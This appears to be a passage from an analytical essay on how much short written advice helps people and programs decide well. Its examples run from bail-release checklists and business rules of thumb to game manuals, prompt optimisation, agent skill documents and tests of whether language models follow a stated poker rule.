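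The method first selects a few facts, adding at each step the one that most improves the prediction. It then fits a *regularised* regression, a statistical model that penalises large weights, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Finally, it rescales the weights so that the largest is, say, 3 or −3, and rounds them to whole numbers. Weights of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 would become 3, 1 and −1.

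Their main example is American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial or require bail. In the jurisdiction they studied, the legal question is whether the defendant will return to court. They had records of 165,000 cases involving non-violent offences. Their checklist uses only the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates.

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
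|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases everyone with ten points or fewer. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date has eight points and is released, while a 22-year-old with the same record has 12 and must post bail. The rule fits in twenty words: "Allow no missed court dates under 26, one up to 30, two up to 50 and any number after that." A reader who already knows that risk falls with age and rises with missed dates would need only eight bits to identify the right rule, because five age groups and five levels of missed dates allow only 252 rules of this kind.

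Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84% of defendants and that 13.6% of all defendants would fail to appear. The judges released 69%, and 13.3% of all defendants failed to appear. The rule would require bail from about half as many people with almost no increase in missed court dates. A *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, did no better with 64 facts about each case. Release rates varied widely among the judges, from only half of defendants to more than 90%.

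These are estimates because nobody knows whether a defendant held in jail would have come to court if released. Jung and colleagues estimated those outcomes with a statistical model. The judges may have noticed something in court that the records leave out, so the researchers also tested the effect of a hidden factor that could double a defendant's odds both of release and of missing court. The estimated failure rate usually changed by only about half a percentage point.

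No judge used the checklist in this study, so the results measure the quality of the advice, not how well people would apply it. Adding two numbers is easy, but the flowchart experiments suggest that many readers would still depart from the rule.

### Whether simple rules can beat complex models

Jung and colleagues also tried their method on 22 public datasets, with tasks such as identifying malignant cells. They measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Checklists with at most five facts and weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87%, about the same as regression models that used all the available facts (38 on average). Random forests averaged 92%. If that is the best attainable score, the checklists closed 88% of the gap between guessing and the best.

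Their explanation is that a decision often depends only on which side of a threshold a case falls. Small errors in the score don't matter unless they move a case across it. If A is the original model's result, and rounding and leaving out facts add random errors whose variance is γ times the spread within each group, the new result is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that achieves 92% would still achieve 84% with errors as large as the ordinary variation between similar cases (γ = 1).

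The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can predict better than complex models when data are scarce, even if the person using them has unlimited time. A complex model has to estimate many weights, and with few examples its estimates will partly reflect coincidences. A rule with weights fixed in advance may be slightly wrong, but a misleading sample can't make it worse.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose the correct weights for two clues differ by 0.2. A simple rule weights the clues equally, so its squared error is always 0.04. A full model estimates the difference from n examples, with an average squared error of 1/n. The usual reply to Gigerenzer is that a statistician can regularise the model by shrinking the estimated difference towards zero. The last column uses the ideal amount of shrinkage.

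| Examples | Equal weights | Full estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

With fewer than 25 examples, the simple rule beats the full estimate, as Gigerenzer argues. The shrunken estimate beats both at every sample size, but finding the ideal amount of shrinkage requires knowing the true difference. With only five examples, a statistician could easily shrink too little and do worse than the simple rule. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can choose a suitable amount of shrinkage when they have little data.

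The results on the 22 datasets fit the reply better than the stronger claim, since the checklists roughly matched regularised regression and did not beat it. But Jung and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so their results provide little evidence about very scarce data. Someone writing advice can also combine simple rules with regularised regression, because select-regress-and-round uses a regularised model to find a rule that a person can apply without a computer.

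### Rules of thumb for small businesses

There is no table of correct answers for running a business, so researchers have to compare what happens to people who receive different advice. In *Keeping It Simple*, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) worked with a bank in the Dominican Republic to compare two courses for owners of very small businesses, one on standard accounting and the other on simple financial rules of thumb. The sample was 1,193 existing clients of the bank, studied between 2006 and 2008, according to *Keeping it Simple*, a summary by IPA, the organisation that carried out the trial.

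The rules of thumb improved the owners' financial practices, the quality of their reporting and their revenues. According to IPA, owners offered the rules-of-thumb course were 6 to 12 percentage points more likely to keep accounts and to separate business from personal expenses. In an earlier version of the paper, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2010) report no significant effect from the accounting course. This contrast alone is weak evidence that the rules-of-thumb course was better, because two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

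The simple course had a larger effect on owners who started with weaker skills or poor financial practices, perhaps because they had the most to learn and the accounting course was too demanding for them. Both courses were much longer than a page of advice, so the trial is better evidence about what to teach than about how few words are enough. We also can't tell how much of the gap either course closed, because nobody knows how much these businesses could have earned.

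### Choosing among an AI mentor's suggestions

Weaker businesses fared very differently in a later trial. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and randomly chose some of them to receive access to a business assistant based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. These owners could ask it about any problem they had.

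The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. This average seems to combine two opposite effects. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference appears to come from which suggestions they carried out.

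Suppose an assistant offers several ideas, of which some would raise profits by 20% and the rest would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good idea 80% of the time gains 14% on average, while one who does so only 20% of the time loses 4%. To gain on average, an owner has to pick a good idea more than a third of the time. A longer list of sensible-sounding suggestions could therefore help owners who judge ideas well and hurt those who judge them poorly, even if they all read the same text.

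Recognising good advice evidently takes some of the skill the advice is supposed to provide. The Dominican course may have helped weaker owners partly because its teachers had chosen a few rules for them. The two trials can't establish this because they differ in too many other ways, including country, period and form of advice. Better models should give fewer harmful suggestions than GPT-4 did, but owners will still have to decide which suggestions suit their business.

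In a more direct test, experienced owners would remove the bad suggestions before the other owners saw them. If the weaker businesses then gained as much as the stronger ones, their difficulty was choosing good advice. If they still fell behind, they probably also needed help carrying it out.

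## Texts for game-playing programs: manuals, playbooks and optimised prompts

A program can play the same game hundreds of times with a text and hundreds of times without it, whereas nobody can rerun a year of business to test different advice. Researchers can also scramble the text, add a sentence to it or give it to another program.

### A program that read the Civilization II manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) gave a program the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game in which players build cities, develop technology and compete for territory. The manual has 2,083 sentences, or about 35,000 words, and covers the rules, the interface and some basic strategy, such as building cities near rivers.

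At the start of each game, the program's only clue to the language was that 135 of the manual's words also appear as labels in the game. It had to learn the rest by playing. For every action that one of its units could take, it picked the sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant and guessed which words described an action and which described a situation. It combined these words with facts about the game to estimate Q, the value of the action. It then played 500 simulated continuations of 20 turns each and compared Q with R, its final score divided by its opponent's. After each simulation, it changed its parameters by

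α(R − Q)∇Q,

where ∇Q shows how Q responds to each parameter and α is a small constant. If irrigating land near a city turned out better than expected while a sentence about irrigation was in use, the program became more likely to connect the two in future.

The table shows how often each version beat the game's built-in computer player. In the shorter test, a game still undecided after 100 turns did not count as a win.

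| Program | Won within 100 turns | Won, full-length games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learner, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Neural network, shuffled manual | 40.3% | Not reported |
| Neural network, manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The manual raised the network's win rate by 27.6 percentage points in the shorter test, closing 37% of the gap to winning every game. But the network given the manual was also larger, because it had extra parts for processing sentences. To control for this, Branavan and colleagues randomly shuffled the manual's words, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the sentences. The win rate still rose by 14.2 points, so about half of the manual's apparent benefit did not depend on the meaning of its sentences.

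The remaining 13.4 points are 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the sentences probably helped. They may have helped by more than 13.4 points, since a shuffled manual still contains words like "irrigate" that a program can learn to associate with actions.

Branavan and colleagues also gave the program random portions of the manual and found that its win rate rose linearly with the amount of text. This does not rule out diminishing returns, because the rise would be roughly linear even if only a few dozen sentences helped. A random half of the manual would contain, on average, half of those sentences. An experiment on short advice would have to put the most useful sentences first.

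### Ten answers from an Atari manual

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used two- to three-page manuals for four Atari games. One language model searched the manual for answers to questions such as what the player is trying to do and what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second model read those answers and decided whether a player who wants to win should hit the ghost. A yes added 5 points to the reward each time the player hit that object, and a no subtracted 5. An ordinary learning program then played the game with these adjusted rewards.

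This is a form of reward shaping. The method queries the manual about at most ten objects per game, so at most ten bits of information from the manual reach the player. The table shows the scores of A2C, a standard learning program, and Agent57, a much more advanced one.

| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
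| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

The scores were identical when Wikipedia replaced the official manual, presumably because both texts led to the same answers. These few bits helped so much partly because Wu and colleagues withheld the game's own points until the end of each game. A program whose score rises whenever it eats a pellet has less need of a manual to learn that pellets are good. In the fourth game, Skiing, the rewards already come at the end, and the manual improved the score by 60%.

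Language models can read a manual directly. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 23 Atari games into written descriptions and tested three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some received a manual summary of up to 300 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Others received 400 tokens from a game played by a trained program, showing every tenth situation and the action the program took.

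Manuals and demonstrations improved scores by more than 100% on average, but that figure pools the two, so we cannot tell from it which worked better. The models scored below 10% of the human level in more than 90% of cases, so even a doubled score can be far below human level. A model that goes from 4% to 8% of the human score closes only about 4% of the gap between them. The demonstrations left out nine of every ten moments, which must be a serious handicap in games that depend on timing.

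### Searching for a better prompt

All these texts existed before anyone thought of giving them to a program. Prompt optimisation instead searches for the text that makes a language model perform best. As with imitative generalisation, there is no way to calculate which change of wording would help, so the optimiser uses a language model to generate suggestions.

A prompt optimiser starts with a simple instruction and lets the model play some games or attempt some tasks. A second model reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the instruction. The optimiser tests the new version and keeps it if the results improve. Ideally, it chooses the final version using games not used in the rewriting.

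*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known methods of this kind. The method can optimise a system with several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and another for answering a question from the results, by rewriting one prompt at a time. The model that rewrites the prompt is given the system's reasoning and score on a small batch of tasks, along with any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate, larger set of tasks.

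GEPA sometimes builds its next version from a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt A scores 0.7 on three tasks and 0.3 on a fourth, while prompt B scores 0.2 on the first three and 0.9 on the fourth. A has the better average, but B may contain the only useful idea for the fourth task. GEPA first discards any prompt that another one matches or beats on every task. It then picks among the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best, so it builds on A three times in four and on B otherwise. It can also combine parts of two versions. This helps it avoid getting stuck with an early rule, as greedy search can in blackjack.

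Agrawal and colleagues compared the prompt optimiser GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters. GEPA did 6% better on average across six tasks, and up to 20% better, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. It also improved results by 13% overall, compared with 5.6% for the leading earlier prompt optimiser. GEPA probably needed so few attempts because a written record of an attempt may show exactly which step failed, whereas a win or loss carries at most one bit of information.

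The prompts grew considerably, one of them from nine words, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", to several hundred. The final version included an instruction to search for what the first document had left out, with examples such as looking up a whole region when the document covered only one parish. None of the six tasks was a game. They included mathematics, answering questions from several documents and following detailed instructions.

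### Sixty-eight words about putting things down

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to BabyAI, a set of simple tasks on a grid. The player sees only nearby squares and has to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, put one object next to another, or pick up one object and go to another. The reader was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model from 2025.

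They tested a plain prompt, which lists the actions, and a hand-written one, which also explains how to finish each task, explore and plan. They tried each prompt with a single model and with a two-part player, in which one copy of the model describes what matters in the scene and another chooses the action. The word counts below are approximate and include both parts. "PutNext" is the task of putting one object next to another.

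| Player | Prompt | Words | Success, all five tasks | Success, PutNext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Plain | 130 | 29.3% | 0% |
| Single model | Hand-written | 700 | 58.5% | 0% |
| Two-part | Plain | 150 | 59.8% | 10.0% |
| Two-part | Hand-written | 830 | 65.5% | 8.3% |
| Two-part | Hand-written, then optimised | 900 for PutNext | 79.2% | 72.5% |

Splitting the job in two helped the single model as much as adding nearly 600 words of guidance. Organising the reader's work can therefore achieve some of what advice does.

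Optimisation closed 40% of the remaining gap for the two-part player with the hand-written prompt, but 94% of that gain came from the task PutNext. The winning PutNext prompt differs from the hand-written one only by a 68-word passage, which closed 70% of the gap on that task. The passage can be summarised in 19 words: "To put an object beside another, face the second from two squares away and drop the first between them."

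The hand-written prompt included instructions to drop the object when next to the target and to face the target directly. A player who did both had no empty square in front to drop the object on. The longer prompt therefore did no better than the plain one on this task until the optimiser added the missing rule.

This rule is barely strategic advice by the standard used for tic-tac-toe and chess, because it mostly explains what the "drop" action does. Fernandes and colleagues gave the optimiser, but not the player, a description of how the grid world works. Much of the optimiser's achievement was identifying which of those facts the player needed, and in this respect the rule resembles the early messages in chains of video-game players.

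Optimising the plain prompts raised the single model's score from 29.3% to 49.0%, but the two-part player's only from 59.8% to 62.2%. No prompt optimised for another task raised the score on PutNext above 15%. The optimiser seems to have needed both failures on the task itself and a reasonable draft prompt to correct.

The search also took a lot of computation. Each cycle of play and revision on PutNext used about 10 million tokens, so a run of 20 cycles used roughly 200 million to produce the 68-word passage. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the passage to a single accepted change, but their table lists four accepted changes for that run, so it may have developed in stages.

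The optimiser had to keep only the changes that helped. When it accepted every rewrite, it found a version of the same rule and reached 70.0% success on PutNext, but then kept editing. Success fell back to 8.3% with the final prompt, which included instructions for the player to drop an object only while facing the target but also to turn away from the target before dropping it.

Scores on the selection games only roughly predicted later success. With 20 games per test, a single game changes the score by five points. One PutNext prompt gained five points on the selection games and then succeeded in 77.5% of new games, while another gained 20 points and succeeded in 41.7%. An optimiser that tries many prompts on few games will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

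### Playbooks that agents write for themselves

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that writes its own advice. At the start, it is given only the available actions, not the rules of the game. Every five games, a language model reads the record and updates a rulebook on how the game works and a playbook on how to win. During play, the model uses both to judge the position and predict the result of each action.

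After training, the agent won 54% of its games in Minesweeper, 97% in Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) and 84% in a small version of Sokoban. The untrained model, given the true rules, won 26% in Minesweeper and 79% in Frozen Lake.

Reinforcement learning was also changing the model's parameters, so these gains do not measure the effect of the notes alone. In a better test, the model trained on Frozen Lake wrote notes on Minesweeper with its parameters frozen. It won 47% of the time, so 21 of the 28 points gained in Minesweeper did not require training on that game. Its results improved as it revised the notes, which suggests that the notes helped, but practice on Frozen Lake may also have improved its general reasoning. Testing the same frozen model without notes would separate the two effects.

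The playbook contains good tactics, such as the rule that if a square showing the number n has exactly n hidden neighbours, all of them must be mines. It also advises against opening edge or corner squares early, on the grounds that they have fewer neighbours and reveal less. That advice is doubtful for the first move. With three mines placed at random on a 5-by-5 board, every square is equally likely to hide a mine, but a corner has a 58% chance of showing 0, which opens all its neighbours, compared with 24% for a square away from the edge. An agent can evidently improve while following some bad advice that it wrote itself.

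People now write similar documents for language models that do office or technical work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills" on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with examples or small programs. The instructions may explain how to do that type of task but must not contain the answer to the test task.

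Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. On average, they closed 25.5% of each combination's gap to a perfect score. These figures probably overstate the benefit for tasks in general, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Skills with at most three parts worked better than larger collections.

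In three of the combinations, the model also wrote its own skills before attempting the task.

| Model | No skill | Human-written | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills at all. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes never opened the documents they had written, spent effort on writing them instead of on the task, or confidently wrote down something false. According to *SoK* (2026), the loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. The two figures come from different models and tasks, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that even tasks with the same name changed between versions.

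The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* wrote its notes after playing, whereas these models wrote theirs before trying the task, so their notes contained no new information. This may explain why self-written advice seemed to help in one study and did harm in the other.

Even good skills help less when a model has to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used the SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,000 other skills. Performance fell substantially when models had to decide whether to open the right document, and fell again when it was surrounded by irrelevant ones, so a larger library of advice can make performance worse.

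### New skill or old knowledge

A prompt can give a model knowledge it lacks or get it to use knowledge it already has. A prompt that does only the second may seem very effective with one model and be useless with another. Success rates alone cannot distinguish the two effects, but several kinds of experiment can help.

One control is to replace the advice with irrelevant text of equal length. The shuffled Civilization manual served as this control and accounted for half of the apparent benefit. The BabyAI study compared a 150-word prompt with an 830-word one, so some of the difference could come from length, although the large PutNext gain came from only 68 added words.

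Wrong advice can also test whether a text helps through its content or only by encouraging the model to think harder. The content mattered a lot on PutNext, where the player succeeded about 8% of the time with the original instruction, 72.5% with the correct rule and 8.3% with the contradictory rules.

The benchmark's own plain prompt also wrongly describes "pick up" as taking the object below, when it takes the object in front. With this prompt, the single model succeeded in 17% of the tasks that require picking something up, compared with 81% with the hand-written prompt. On the task that only requires going to an object, the figures were 80% and 94%. The two prompts differ in many other ways, but the wrong description is the most likely cause of the large gap on pick-up tasks.

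An invented game would be a cleaner test, because the model cannot have read about it. Minesweeper and Sokoban are too well known. *TextAtari* includes a version that replaces words such as "ghost" with "item", but it still gives a summary from which a model could easily recognise the game. For BabyAI, researchers could change the rules so that "drop" places an object behind the player. The 68-word passage should then hurt performance, and a corrected version should restore the benefit. If both passages worked equally well in both games, the benefit would not come from the specific rule.

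The SkillsBench results are indirect evidence that the skill documents supplied knowledge the models lacked. Human-written skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that models had already learned more about the latter two fields in training, though they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

The poor results of self-written skills also suggest that human-written documents do more than remind a model of what it already knows. Otherwise, the model's own documents should have worked nearly as well. But models that overlooked their documents or wasted effort writing them would have done badly whether or not that is true.

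How much a text helps one model in one harness is a poor guide to how much it will help with another model or harness. In SkillsBench, all 18 combinations of model and harness improved when given the documents, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The correlation between unaided score and gain was about zero, although weaker models might have gained most if the documents mainly supplied missing knowledge, and stronger ones if they mainly drew out existing knowledge. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions. MiniMax M3 rose from 29.7% to 53.0%, just above the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 scored without the documents in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in one harness and 11.1 in another.

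### Stating a rule and not following it

Readers can also fail to apply a rule they know and can repeat. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with language models playing Texas hold'em. A player's equity is the chance of winning the hand, and the pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call. The models had to write down their equity, the pot odds, the rule and their decision before acting.

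Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the action the rule recommends in 62% of 1,928 decisions. Among the errors that Wang could interpret, 38% came from bad estimates of equity, 29% were close decisions, and 33% contradicted the rule the model had just written down. In one case, the model put its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, restated the rule, under which it should have raised with those figures, and then called because the hand was "marginal".

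Of 218 such contradictions, 99.5% were too cautious. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern. DeepSeek-Reasoner, trained to reason at length, contradicted the rule much less often (8% of its errors) and had more trouble estimating equity. Both models almost always carried out the decision they had stated, with exceptions in only 0.7% and 1.4% of cases, so the contradictions arose when the models went from the rule to a decision.

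Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to second-guess it. Contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the rule rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The extra instruction contained no new information about poker, so the improvement is a clear example of drawing out an existing ability.

In another of Wang's tests, giving models the rule didn't reliably raise their agreement with the reference, but the reference didn't match the prompt. Haiku's agreement went from 53.1% to 54.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 55.9% to 49.3%, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's from 54.7% to 59.9%. The prompt allowed a model to "call or raise" whenever its equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference counted only a raise as correct if the margin was large, so a model could follow the prompt perfectly and still be marked wrong.

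The reference rule is also bad poker strategy in some situations. If nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. A cautious model may sometimes have played better by ignoring it. So although the study is good evidence about whether models follow stated rules, it is weak evidence about whether following them would have won more money.

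*TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that coaches people in a commercial open-world game. A strategy that suits one player may be useless to another who lacks the right characters, so TactiNavi stores the requirements separately from the advice and checks them against the player's account. The coach offers an alternative if a requirement is not met, and if this is unknown, it looks up the missing information or asks for it.

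The researchers replayed real requests, then altered the players' accounts so that a requirement was false or unknown. The last column shows how often the coach misapplied a strategy in the altered cases.

| What the coach received | Tokens | Correct on real requests | Misapplied when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts about the game | 767 | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Strategies in ordinary prose | 1,298 | 82.5% | 18.1% |
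| Strategies with checked conditions | 1,477 | 82.0% | 10.4% |
| The same without the results of the checks | 1,246 | 75.6% | 21.5% |

On real requests, prose was as good as explicit conditions. Explicit conditions did better only when circumstances changed. Similarly, people who learned a planning strategy from a tutor kept using it where it wasn't especially effective. The evidence that explicit conditions do better is thin, because it rests on 36 original requests and only five stable pairs of answers differed, all in the same direction (p = 0.062). Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the coaching and did not test whether players won more often.

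Their results also show how easily a writer can mistake luck for a successful revision. When they reran the coach without changing anything, it corrected 38.4% of the answers it had previously got wrong. Of 15 revisions that the developers had already released, 13 showed no gain beyond this random variation. Another improved accuracy by 25 percentage points on the questions it targeted but reduced it by 20.8 points on other questions, so only one of the 15 would have passed the researchers' checks.
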